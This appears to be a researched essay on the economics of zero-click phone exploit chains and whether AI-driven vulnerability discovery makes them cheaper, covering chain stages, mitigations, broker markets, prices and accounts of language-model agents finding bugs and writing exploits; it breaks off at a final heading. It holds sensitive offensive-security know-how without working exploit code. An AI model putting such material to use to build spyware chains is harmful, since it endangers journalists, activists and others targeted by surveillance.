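# AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Price of Zero-Click Exploit Chains for Phones

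## How a phone is hacked without a click, and how such exploits are sold

A zero-click exploit chain is a sequence of attacks on a phone's software that gives an outsider control of the phone without the owner doing anything, such as opening a link or installing an app. The owner usually sees no sign of the attack. Governments use these chains to plant spyware, which copies messages, tracks location and switches on the microphone. Their targets include criminal suspects, but also journalists, activists and political opponents. The best-known spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It infected the phones of 22 people at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro.

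Brokers advertise payments of millions of dollars for an exploit chain that works on current phones, and Apple wrote in October 2025 that the spyware chains it sees in real attacks cost millions to develop. In 2026 language models began finding large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software, and chains are built from such flaws. Whether this makes chains cheaper depends on what else goes into one and what the buyer is paying for.

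### From an incoming message to control of the phone

A vulnerability, or "bug" for short, is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to make a device do what the attacker wants. Both are called zero-days until the product's maker learns of the flaw. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch that some devices lack.

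One exploit is rarely enough on a modern phone, because the operating system runs each app in a sandbox, which keeps the app away from other apps' data and the system's own controls. Attackers therefore join several exploits into a chain. Google's Threat Analysis Group found in *Buying Spying* (2024), its study of the spyware industry, that a chain often contains three or four zero-day exploits. Together, they usually run the attacker's code on the phone, break out of the sandbox, and obtain full privileges.

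A zero-click attack gets in through data that the phone processes by itself. Phones decode pictures, sound and documents in incoming messages to show a preview or build a transcript. *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (CERT-FR, 2025), a study by the French government's cybersecurity agency, explains that the attack triggers the vulnerability while the phone handles a message or call, before anything appears on the screen. Attackers often target code for media formats because a phone supports many formats and each needs its own decoder.

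Google's Pixel 9 had an opening of this kind. Google's Messages app transcribes incoming audio automatically, using every decoder on the phone, including one from Dolby for a format common in films and television. Few people send voice messages in that format, because Android phones cannot record it. Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that hunts for zero-days, found a bug in the Dolby decoder and built a complete exploit chain on it to show that this was possible.

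The decoder runs in a restricted process, so an attacker who controls it does not yet control the phone. The next target is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can access. Project Zero reached it through a bug in a driver, the software the kernel uses to operate a piece of hardware. The restricted process could access that driver directly, so the same bug allowed Project Zero to escape the sandbox and take control of the kernel, and the chain needed only two bugs. A chain against Samsung phones that the Spanish vendor Variston supplied in 2022 used six bugs.

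FORCEDENTRY, an NSO Group exploit chain for iPhones, went through similar stages. Researchers caught it in 2021 in an attack on a Saudi human rights defender. The attackers sent a PDF file disguised as a GIF image over iMessage. The phone opened it in a process with looser restrictions than the one Apple had built to contain hostile messages, and a bug in the PDF code let the attackers run instructions there. A second bug, in the channel through which iOS programs call one another, let them escape that process's sandbox. Google's Threat Analysis Group infers that the chain included at least one more exploit, because installing Pegasus requires full privileges, but nobody recovered it. Apple later broke the chain by moving GIF handling into the stricter process.

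An attacker who has a bug for every stage must still get past mitigations, which are defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Some limit which requests a process can make to the kernel. Others place the kernel at a random position in memory, so the attacker can't rely on a fixed address. Still others stop a program that tries to access memory outside its own area.

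Project Zero's account shows roughly how much work mitigations add for an attacker. The two exploits took about eleven person-weeks, eight for the decoder and three for a basic version of the driver exploit. The Pixel 9 lacked a filter on the decoder process that several other Android phones had, and its randomisation of the kernel's position did not work. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least one person-month and working randomisation about six weeks, together nearly doubling the effort. By January 2026 the team had not managed to exploit the Dolby bug on the iPhone or the Mac, because Apple's build of the decoder includes a check that stops it writing outside its memory.

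Some attackers also want persistence, the ability of spyware to survive a restart, which most phone spyware lacks. According to CERT-FR, the attacker usually has to compromise the phone again after each reboot, but the infection is harder to detect because it leaves no lasting traces. Many government customers accept this tradeoff and reinfect the target.

### Zero-click, one-click and attacks through advertisements

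A one-click attack needs the victim to do something, typically open a link. The later stages can be the same as in a zero-click attack. Buyers care about the difference because a wary target may never open the link, and a suspicious message can end up with an investigator. Apple's bug bounty, the reward it pays researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, is also higher for zero-click chains, with a top award of $2 million compared with $1 million for one-click chains.

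Attacks through advertisements have no settled name. The exploit starts when an advertisement loads in an app or web page that the victim opened for some other reason. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026), written for the phone security company iVerify, places these attacks between one-click and zero-click attacks. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, calls them zero-click. That label fits the victim's experience, since people can't reasonably learn to avoid scrolling past advertisements. Parker's distinction is more useful for comparing prices. An exploit in an advertisement arrives as web content, much as it would after a click on a link, and the attacker must wait for the target to load the page. An exploit in a message can reach a phone that nobody is using. The two need different bugs at the point of entry, so the price of one is weak evidence about the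 price of the other.

### How fuzzers and language models find bugs

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. To test a video decoder, a fuzzer makes millions of slightly broken video files and records which ones crash it. Modern fuzzers track which parts of the program each file exercises, keep the files that reach new code, and alter those further to reach deeper code. Checks built into the test version of the program stop it at the first illegal memory access, even if the error would otherwise go unnoticed. Fuzzing costs little to run around the clock, but it covers only the code that someone has set it up to test, and it is poor at producing inputs that must satisfy several unusual conditions at once. Google Project Zero thinks fuzzing would probably have missed the Dolby bug, and as far as the team knows, Google's fuzzing of Pixel phones did not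 cover that decoder.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic searches software for security vulnerabilities with a language-model agent. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in a paragraph of plain English, to find one. The model first ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug; a file that interprets raw data from the internet scores high. Many copies of the agent then work in parallel, each on a different file. Each agent reads the code, picks out a possible flaw, runs the program to test the idea, and repeats this, using debugging tools if needed. It then either concludes that there is no bug or writes a report that includes a demonstration. A final agent checks whether the reported bug is real and important,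 to filter out flaws that matter only in very unusual circumstances. Human experts check the most severe findings again before anyone contacts the software's maintainers.

The two methods overlap in practice. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a study of the economics of bug finding, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out that Mozilla built its model-driven search of the Firefox browser on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. They argue that the value comes more from the whole pipeline, in which tools test the model's proposals, than from the model's untested bug reports.

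Decades of fuzzing did not make phone exploits cheap, because finding a bug is only the first step. A crash may not be exploitable. If it is, turning it into a reliable exploit is separate work, and an exploit that runs on a test machine may fail against a phone with all its mitigations switched on. Fuzzing made some classes of bug easier to find but left most of the later work as it was. Language models can also write exploit code, so the precedent may not hold for them.

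### Who buys and sells

A researcher who finds a bug in a phone can report it to the maker for a bounty or sell it to someone who will keep it secret. Exploit brokers buy from researchers and sell mostly to governments and their suppliers. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 think-tank study that draws on interviews with people in the business, distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker often passes on a single component, while a reseller adds training and technical support to a finished spyware product and sells the package in countries that the original vendor cannot or would rather not supply directly.

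Spyware vendors such as NSO Group and Intellexa employ their own bug hunters and also buy exploits from others. They sell governments a working system that includes the exploits, the spyware, the servers that control it and software for sorting the data it collects. Google was tracking about 40 such vendors in early 2024. James Sadowski, an analyst at Google, told Decipher (2026), a security news site, that these companies often sell "turn-key solutions for the entire attack lifecycle", which brings in customers who could not have built a chain themselves. The government customer chooses the targets and runs the operation. Some states also build their own tools or have national contractors build them, so some exploits are never offered for sale and have no market price.

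An exploit's price rises each time a middleman resells it. People the Atlantic Council interviewed put the markup at 10 to 15 percent per resale, so three brokers in a row would raise the price by between a third and a half. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026), an essay by the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, cites two former brokers who put the commission at 15 to 17 percent. Deals depend on reputation, which is not always reliable. The Atlantic Council also heard of intermediaries who sell one exploit to several vendors, which raises the chance that someone discovers it and the maker fixes the flaw.

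Phone makers such as Apple and Google also pay for bugs, but they do so to fix them. A broker's customer needs the bug to stay secret, because once it is fixed it is worth little to anyone on phones that have the update.

### Four goods and several kinds of price

Much confusion about the price of hacking a phone comes from conflating four things that Ellis separates: the bug, the exploit, the chain, and the access to a target that the customer wants. Published prices exist for each, but they come from different sellers and buyers.

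| Good | What the buyer receives | Usual buyers | A published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Knowledge of a flaw and a way to reproduce it | The product's maker | $1,000 from Apple for a low-impact report outside its main categories |
| Exploit | Working code for a stage of an attack | Brokers, spyware vendors, makers | Up to $300,000 from Apple for a one-click browser exploit joined to a sandbox escape |
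| Chain | Exploits that together lead from first contact to full control | Spyware vendors, governments, makers | $2 million from Apple for a zero-click chain, before bonuses |
| Maintained access | The ability to infect chosen phones for a set period, with new exploits when old ones stop working | Governments | €8 million, Intellexa's asking price for a one-click system |

The Intellexa figure comes from a commercial offer that leaked in 2022, so it is too old to be a guide to current prices, but the offer's terms show what maintained access includes. For €8 million, the customer could run spyware on ten Android or iOS devices at a time and carry out up to 100 infections, all within its own country. Reaching phones with SIM cards from five more countries cost another €1.2 million, and persistence cost another €3 million. The base price included a year of maintenance, during which Intellexa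 would supply a new exploit if a maker patched a vulnerability in the chain.

The cost of keeping that promise depends on what has changed. When Google Project Zero (2026) adapted its Pixel 9 chain to the Pixel 10 in May, the decoder exploit needed little more than new memory positions for the new phone's version of the software. But Google had already patched the Dolby bug in January, so a vendor with customers on updated phones would have had to find another way in and write a new exploit. Ellis estimates that for the best-defended devices, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of a chain entering service.

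Development cost, meaning the cost of finding the bugs and building the chain, has no fixed relation to price, as the Pixel 9 chain illustrates. Project Zero prepared for about three weeks before finding the decoder bug in under two days, and spent four weeks building a tool to analyse drivers before finding the driver bug in under one. With the eleven weeks of exploit writing, the work took roughly eighteen weeks. If each week was 40 hours of one person's work, at the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for an expert checking bug reports, the labour cost $72,000 to $180,000. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense was advertising up to $5 million for Android exploits.

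The sum is too low for a commercial chain. It leaves out other decoders that the team examined with mixed results, the years it takes to train such people, and the work of making a demonstration run quietly and reliably on many models of phone. A buyer also pays for things that are not labour at all. Pesoli and colleagues write the price of any such product as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X the exclusivity and operational conditions attached to it, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the availability of substitutes. They give f no particular form, so the expression is a checklist and cannot yield a number. Production cost is absent from it because cost limits supply and affects price only by that route. Substitutes can matter as much as scarcity. CERT-FR observes that some companies and states avoid zero-click research altogether and reach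 a target through the phone network, with the operator's help or by breaking into its systems.

Three kinds of price also need to be distinguished. An offer price is the most a broker publicly says it will pay, and is meant to attract sellers. Ellis treats a broker's price list as an upper bound on the market, not a record of sales. A realised price is what a buyer paid, according to documents, which are rare because both sides want secrecy. The price a government pays for spyware covers servers, training and support as well as exploits, and the vendor can spread the cost of one chain over many customers. An €8 million contract therefore can't be used to work out what the chain inside it cost to build or would have sold for on its own.

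AI could move these figures in different directions. Cheaper bug search lowers development costs for anyone who uses it, and Apple and Google can use it as well as NSO Group can. A vendor whose costs fall may still charge its customers the old price. Single bugs could become plentiful while chains stay expensive, if the hard part is joining bugs together and getting past the mitigations. And if phone makers use the same tools to find and patch bugs sooner, a government could end up paying more for a year of access even though each chain costs less to build. Whether AI makes phone hacking cheaper therefore depends on which of the four goods is meant, whether the measure is cost or price, and whether the question is about the researcher, the vendor, the government or the phone maker.

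## The case that AI makes phone exploit chains cheaper

People who expect phone exploit chains to get cheaper argue that chains are expensive mainly because few people can build them, and that language models can now do much of that work, from reading code for bugs to writing and testing exploits. They expect this to lower development costs, so that existing spyware vendors build more chains, new vendors enter the market, and competition lowers the prices governments pay.

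### Why few people can build a chain

A chain is code and knowledge, so most of its development cost is skilled labor. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, in *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks* (2026), write that the people able to build one for iOS work for Apple, offensive security firms, government agencies, or defensive companies. The techniques for getting past Apple's mitigations are trade secrets that a handful of firms have built up over years. Both researchers work for iVerify, which sells phone security and benefits when customers believe that attacks are spreading.

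Wages alone can't explain the prices, though. The labour in Google Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain cost at most $180,000, under 4 percent of the $5 million that Crowdfense was advertising for Android exploits in 2024. A commercial chain takes more work, but even if it took five times as much, eliminating all labour costs would save less than a fifth of the advertised price. Scarcity gives a stronger reason to expect AI to lower prices. Buyers have few alternative suppliers, so the people who can build a chain can charge far more than their labour costs. If AI lets many more teams do the work, much of that premium should disappear.

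The Atlantic Council makes this argument in *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching*, published in May 2026, a week after Google reported the first zero-day that criminals had developed with AI. The article argues that the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities has held back the spyware market, above all for iOS, where only a few vendors can keep the necessary talent. In 2025 spyware vendors topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China, so they have a lot to gain from cheaper ones.

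Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, describes the same shortage from the researcher's side in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Elite exploit developers once had to learn dull details such as how font libraries arrange their data in memory, because browsers process fonts that an attacker can supply, and knowing how that code worked helped them turn a crash into a reliable exploit. Ptacek estimates that researchers have spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on puzzles like this. Few people had the patience and skill for this work, and those who did aimed at the most valuable targets. Ptacek concludes that a "scarcity of elite attention" has protected software, in addition to its engineered defences.

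### Why exploit work suits language models

Ptacek gives several reasons to think that language-model agents will end this shortage. A leading model has already learned a vast amount of source code, including how the parts of large systems connect, and the published literature on bug classes, the recurring types of mistake that exploits build on. Finding a vulnerability means matching code against those classes and then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw. Models handle this kind of search problem well. The result is easy to check because an exploit either works or fails, and an agent can keep searching without getting bored.

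Ptacek's main example is a search that Nicholas Carlini ran with Claude Opus 4.6, a model older than Mythos Preview. It was a simpler version of Anthropic's file-by-file search and needed only a short script and two plain requests, one to find a vulnerability and one to verify the report. Carlini told Ptacek that almost all the resulting reports were correct, and Anthropic's team used the model to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities.

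The simplicity of the script is also why Ptacek expects sudden rather than gradual improvement. He had imagined agents equipped with fuzzers, code indexers and other specialist tools that a security team would need time to build, but Carlini used none of these. Ptacek connects this to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods with more data and computing power eventually outperform systems designed around human expertise. If exploit skill comes with the general model, everyone with access gets it on the day of release, and a small vendor does not need years to train staff.

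Ptacek argues that agents can also get through several layers of defence, as a phone chain must, because a stack of sandboxes and kernels is, to an agent, the same problem repeated. In March 2026 he predicted that agents would build full chains "soon". The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reports that by October an unreleased Anthropic model had built five working chains in lab tests, on targets that included Safari and Linux. Ptacek also thinks that keeping source code secret offers little protection, since agents can work directly from the compiled program. This matters for the iPhone because Apple publishes only part of iOS's source code.

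Yet Ptacek worries less about phones than about routers, printers and hospital systems, which elite attackers used to ignore and which someone may have to patch in person. Apple and Google, by contrast, have money and expert staff, and their products update themselves. The essay therefore supports the claim that exploits in general will get cheap better than the claim that iPhone chains will.

Sean Heelan, another exploit researcher, put a price on some of this work in January 2026. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and switched on various modern mitigations. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan capped the model output for each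 run, and the capped amount cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. That was more than enough output for all but the hardest task, which took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50, or $150 counting the other agents working on it in parallel.

Heelan concludes that the amount of model output a group can pay for, not the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits. This requires that the agent can search for a solution without human help and can check quickly and accurately whether it has succeeded. Exploit development meets both conditions, since a developer can set up a copy of the target and check whether the exploit makes it do something forbidden. But QuickJS, the target in the experiment, has at most a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the agents used known gaps in the mitigations rather than finding new ways to break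 them.

A veteran researcher raised a related doubt with Ptacek. He or she agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in almost everything, but pointed out that many techniques have never been written down. That is a serious problem for this view, because iOS techniques are among the most secret. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki accept that, until 2026, AI had made iOS bugs easier to find but not easier to exploit. They think the leak of Coruna and DarkSword, two iPhone exploit kits, changed this by putting private techniques where models can learn from them. Work at the security firm Calif suggests how models could learn from such material. In an April 2026 write-up, one of its researchers described using Claude to take apart an iOS Safari exploit and adapt it to a Mac. Claude also wrote a variant of the exploit.

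Models may not always depend on leaks. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes an automated run that found and exploited 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The run used at least ten previously undocumented techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). It cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 per flaw. Android's kernel is a version of Linux, but an attacker who controls only a phone's media decoder can reach much less of it than an ordinary user on a Linux computer.

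### What exploit developers report

Calif has given the most detailed account of faster exploit development on Apple hardware. In May 2026 it announced an exploit that gives an ordinary user of a Mac full control of the machine. The exploit gets past Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defence that Apple spent five years building into its chips to stop attacks that exploit memory errors. The newest iPhones have the same defence. Bruce Dang of Calif found the bugs on 25 April with help from Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif wrote that "small teams can suddenly do things that used to require entire organizations". The model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, but getting past the new defence took human experts working with the model's help.

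The exploit covers only the kernel stage of an attack, and the attacker must already be running code on the Mac. Calif followed it in September by publishing a zero-click worm that spread through WeChat calls on iOS and Android, and in October it showed a series of iPhone attacks, listed in *iPhone* (2026), at a conference in Paris. These demonstrations are good evidence that a small firm can now carry out sophisticated attacks on phones. They are weaker evidence of AI's contribution, because Calif employs some very experienced people and the demonstrations don't show how much time the models saved.

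Other developers report very low costs on easier targets. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told the podcast Security Conversations in October that her automated system, which runs on older Claude models, builds Windows kernel exploit chains for about $180 each. iVerify cites Anthropic's figure of under $2,000 for a full chain, from its account of Mythos Preview, and adds that such work used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. That figure is not for an iPhone. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki suggest that models could help iOS experts finish a job of a couple of months in weeks, days or even hours, but they present this as a scenario and have not measured it.

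Exploit sellers have been more reserved. In Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026), Mark Dowd, who runs the exploit company Vigilant Labs, discussed the pricing of full chains and played down the idea that a model could replace a researcher like Dowd. In November, Dang explained on the same podcast why Calif refuses to sell an iPhone chain valued at $50 million, and described checking the models' output as the new bottleneck. If a buyer would really pay close to $50 million, cheaper development has not yet lowered prices at the top of the market.

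The most important premise is that AI can do the work at every stage. For the Pixel 9 chain, preparing for and finding the two bugs took about seven of the eighteen weeks, and writing the exploits took eleven. An AI that found bugs instantly but could not write exploits would have saved about 40 percent of the time. On a phone with the two missing mitigations in place, exploit writing would have taken roughly 21 weeks, and the same AI would have saved only a quarter of the 28-week total. An AI that made every stage ten times faster would have cut that total to less than three weeks. Automating bug-finding alone therefore saves a moderate share of the time, and that share shrinks as phones get better defended. The large falls in cost predicted on this view require models to get past mitigations as well.

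### How lower costs would spread spyware

The Atlantic Council describes three ways in which cheaper development would make spyware more widely available. First, existing vendors with moderate skill could expand. NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits in reserve and moved to another when a phone maker patched one, and AI would let smaller companies do the same. Cheaper development would also weaken sanctions, which work partly by cutting a vendor off from customers it needs to recover its costs. Suppose a vendor spends $6 million a year on exploits and earns $2 million from each customer. It needs three customers to break even. If AI cuts its spending to $2 million, it needs only one and could survive losing the other two to sanctions.

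Second, new vendors could enter with less capital. The Atlantic Council adds that some governments, including adversaries of the United States, might develop their own tools and buy less. Chains that governments build themselves would add to the number in use without having a market price, which complicates the link between cost and price. Vendors would also be competing for fewer buyers, which should push prices down further.

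The third route is that AI could supply the expertise needed to operate the tools, so that groups other than spyware vendors could use them. The Atlantic Council's evidence is that Coruna and DarkSword reached organised criminals. Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that criminals using the two kits account for about 75 percent of the iPhone spyware infections that iVerify detected. But these criminals obtained finished kits, so we can infer little about AI from their success. Heelan's experiments are also limited evidence for this route, because an agent can practise on a test phone as often as needed, whereas a mistake during a live operation may alert the target and expose the exploit. Heelan expects models to learn to run live operations eventually but considers the evidence for this thinner.

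### What should happen if the view is right

The first sign would be more sellers, particularly companies that can supply working chains for current iPhones without an established research team. Counting spyware companies would not be enough, because many resell other firms' products.

The prices buyers actually pay should also fall. A fair comparison uses contracts that cover a similar number of phones, the same kind of attack and the same promise to replace exploits that stop working. Brokers' advertised offers could stay high for some time after actual prices drop, and so could the prices of vendors that face little competition. Contracts that governments signed before 2026 won't reflect any change until they come up for renewal.

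If AI makes exploit chains cheaper, attackers will probably use more of them. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect that a larger supply would also make operational security less important, since losing an exploit matters less when a replacement is cheap. Investigators would then catch more exploits, because attackers would use more of them and use them less carefully, so the number caught could rise faster than the number in use.

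Finally, poorer buyers should appear, such as small states, local police forces and criminal groups. They may not need zero-days. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki describe a cheaper approach, in which an attacker waits for Apple to patch a bug that someone has already exploited, uses AI to build an exploit for it, and targets people who have not updated. Criminals already attack iPhones with leaked kits, so better evidence that chains have become cheaper would be a group with little money using one it had built itself or bought new.

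## The case that working chains stay scarce and expensive

People who expect phone exploit chains to stay expensive mostly agree that AI has made bugs cheap to find, but they doubt that this will make chains cheap. They argue that a chain sells for what exclusive, working access to a phone is worth to a government with few alternatives. AI could cut the cost of building a chain without making that access common.

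### Where AI enters the price

The most explicit form of this argument is the price model that Pesoli and colleagues published in May 2026. In that model, price depends on usefulness, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and substitutes, not directly on development cost, so cheaper development lowers the price only if it brings in more sellers.

AI doesn't affect some of these factors and has opposing effects on others. A government's wish to read someone's messages doesn't depend on how the seller found the bug. More capable sellers would make chains less scarce, but faster patching and new mitigations would break working ones. Sellers also have a harder time promising exclusivity when a rival with the same model may find the same flaw.

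Substitutes could lower prices even if chains remain hard to build. Ellis's example is a cloud account, which an access broker may sell for about $5,000 and which may contain a backup of the messages the buyer wants. The model has no weights for any of this, and Pesoli and colleagues do not estimate demand or how prices respond to supply. Their forecast for the exploit market is therefore a judgement that the model can't produce by itself.

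### Cheap reports and expensive chains

Pesoli and colleagues forecast "stratification", in which the market will separate into layers instead of getting cheaper all at once. Raw reports of possible flaws will lose value because a model can produce them in bulk and someone still has to check each one. Software makers will pay more for repair packages, which contain a confirmed bug, a way to reproduce it, a tested patch and an explanation of what the patch changes. Production-grade chains will remain a separate good, bought for their reliability and stealth.

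The forecast depends on how often a bug is useless for a chain, either because it gives the wrong kind of control or because it doesn't combine with the others. But a large stock of bugs should make it easier to find one that fits, so cheap discovery may reduce the work of building a chain as well as the time spent searching for bugs.

Two of the paper's three authors, Pesoli and Cavallaro, work at Bynario, a security company whose work the paper cites as an early example of model-assisted bug hunting. They therefore have a stake in the paper's claim that the tools around a model matter as much as the model. The paper calls the effect on the exploit market secondary to its main argument, which concerns defenders, and offers little evidence about chains specifically.

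### A market splitting in two

Ellis argued in April 2026 that the market is already visibly splitting. A few vendors at the top sell full chains, with maintenance included, to national governments for millions of dollars. Companies at the bottom, such as Cellebrite and Grayshift, sell push-button tools to many less skilled customers, including local police. Ellis expects the sellers in between to disappear because a few mid-budget customers cannot pay for custom work that keeps getting harder.

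In this account, working chains stay scarce and expensive mainly because Apple and Google keep adding defences. Ellis measures the effect with figures from a 2019 talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd. Taking over an iPhone and keeping control of it required roughly five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019, because several new defences each needed a bypass. Ellis concludes that the cost of turning bugs into working chains is rising faster than the cost of finding bugs is falling.

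The component count supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The count stops in 2019, and Ellis gives no figures over time for the cost of the later work. Components are also not the same as bugs, and Google Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain needed only two bugs.

The market for cheap tools is a poor guide to zero-click prices. Cellebrite's revenue grew 23 percent to $401 million in 2024, so demand for inexpensive tools is strong. But its forensic products extract data from phones that the police already hold, so they are not a cheaper substitute for Pegasus. Ellis's evidence that the middle of the market is disappearing is even weaker. Ellis cites the spyware vendor Paragon's sales to municipal police as evidence of the split, but later cites Paragon as evidence that mid-market sellers survive.

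Chains also don't always hold their price. The broker Zerodium once cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million because too many researchers were supplying them. Ellis treats the cut as specific to the second tier of the market, and that may be right. But it still shows that a chain can become cheaper when enough people learn to build it, as optimists about AI expect to happen in the top tier.

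Ellis answers that AI helps experts most. The evidence comes from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code, and teams of elite security researchers took the top three places with systems they had built. The result shows that experts build the best tools, but not how well someone without their training could use them.

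Ellis paraphrases a 2026 interview in which Dowd gave a reason to think that specialist training still matters. A model's guesses about where a program is vulnerable all sound plausible. A specialist can tell at once which ones to drop, while someone without that knowledge spends time and money testing them. The specialist's advantage should shrink as models get better at testing their own ideas.

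### Why an exclusive discovery may keep its value

AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection, goes further and denies that discovery itself is becoming a commodity. Its chief executive, Ondrej Vlcek, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* (July 2026) that because many people use the same few models, a simple prompt gives an attacker roughly the same results as it gives the phone maker and every rival researcher. A bug that everyone can find has almost no value to an exploit buyer because it stays secret for almost no time.

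The valuable bugs are then the ones that only one party can find. Vlcek argues that better models do not use up these bugs. Each new model makes some hard bugs easy to find, but it also helps the best searchers find bugs that were previously out of reach, and they can sell those instead. Vlcek adds that the findings of different analysis systems barely overlap, even on the same code. If that holds for phones, a seller with an unusual method could keep a bug secret for some time while public models search the same code.

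The argument explains why a large number of reported bugs need not reduce the price of a rare one, but it depends on hard bugs being necessary. A buyer wants a chain that works and stays secret long enough to use. If replacements are cheap, several ordinary, short-lived bugs might serve as well as one exceptional bug.

Vlcek's price evidence also predates the models in question. Top broker offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, but Crowdfense was already advertising such amounts in 2024. The increase shows that years of fuzzing did not bring down the top offers, but it can't show how they respond to the models of 2026. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Vlcek's article ends by offering the company's product as a way to find what other tools miss.

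### How much cheap bug-finding can save

Simple arithmetic supports part of the case without relying on any company's account of the market. Suppose that finding bugs makes up a share *s* of the cost of building a chain, and that AI makes this work *k* times cheaper while everything else costs the same. Bug-finding now costs *s*/*k* of the old total and the other work still costs 1 − *s*, so the share of the original cost that remains is

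1 − *s* + *s*/*k* = 1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

With *s* at 30 percent and *k* at 100, this comes to 1 − 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.703, so about 70 percent of the cost remains even when bugs become a hundred times cheaper to find. Both inputs are illustrative, but 30 percent is plausible because it falls within the 25 to 40 percent range that the Pixel 9 work suggests.

A tenfold fall in the cost of finding bugs would reduce the total cost of a chain to 73 percent of its original level, and eliminating that cost would reduce the total only to 70 percent. Once AI has made the search ten times cheaper, further progress on the search alone would save a chain builder little more.

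Maintenance reduces the saving further. Ellis expects it to have cost as much as building the chain within 12 to 18 months. At that point, bug-finding at 30 percent of the building cost is only 15 percent of total spending, so making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by about 15 percent. This somewhat understates the saving, because maintenance includes finding replacements for patched bugs, which AI also makes cheaper.

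### If AI cheapens the other stages too

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the cost of the other stages stays fixed. If they become *j* times cheaper, the remaining share of the original cost is *s*/*k* + (1 − *s*)/*j*. With the same illustrative values for *s* and *k*, the result depends almost entirely on *j*.

| Fall in the cost of the other stages | Share of the original cost that remains |
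|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 2 times cheaper | 35% |
| 5 times cheaper | 14% |
| 10 times cheaper | 7% |

A browser exploit from August 2026 suggests that *j* can be large. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the security firm XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a three-bug chain against Chrome on Windows in six days. The AI charges were about $40,000. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with the AI agents, said such work used to take a team of four about six to nine months.

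At the $100 to $250 an hour used earlier for expert labour, the old method would have cost roughly $0.4 million to $1.6 million. Six eight-hour days of one researcher's time plus the AI charges come to about $50,000, which makes the new chain between nine and thirty times cheaper. Cheaper bug-finding alone could explain a fall that large only if the search had made up about nine tenths of the old cost. The agents also wrote first drafts of the exploit, so the later stages almost certainly became cheaper too.

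The six days exclude a good deal of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. People still chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. The chain nearly failed when it turned out that Google already knew about one of the bugs, but XBOW had built spare parts that kept it working.

Defenders of the scarcity view can also point out that this was easier to build than a zero-click phone chain. The victim had to load a web page, and the attack ended with code running outside the browser, whereas phone spyware usually needs control of the kernel. Practitioners report a similar gap between bugs and exploits. In October, Aaron Grattafiori of the security company Umbriel AI explained on the Security Conversations podcast why "the vuln apocalypse hasn't become an exploit apocalypse". On the same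 podcast, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM discussed the limits of models that know only public techniques.

Another argument is that phone makers can make their phones harder to exploit again. Ellis paraphrases Dowd as saying that they have the same models as attackers and far more computing power, and can now quickly redesign software that once took two years to change. New defences can also devalue many chains at once. Calif says Apple's research found that Memory Integrity Enforcement disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including the leaked Coruna and DarkSword kits. But Calif built an exploit that got past that defence on a Mac within a week of finding the bugs, so a new mitigation may not delay attackers for as long as it once did.

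Pesoli and colleagues concede that future systems "may compress some of these stages substantially". They wrote that three months before XBOW's sprint, and the claim that only bug-finding gets cheaper has since become hard to defend, at least for browsers. The claim that price need not follow cost has held up better. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for a chain that cost about $50,000 to build, although Google sets its top reward in advance rather than negotiating for each chain. The $50 million valuation of the iPhone chain that Calif refuses to sell also supports the claim.

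### The prices to expect

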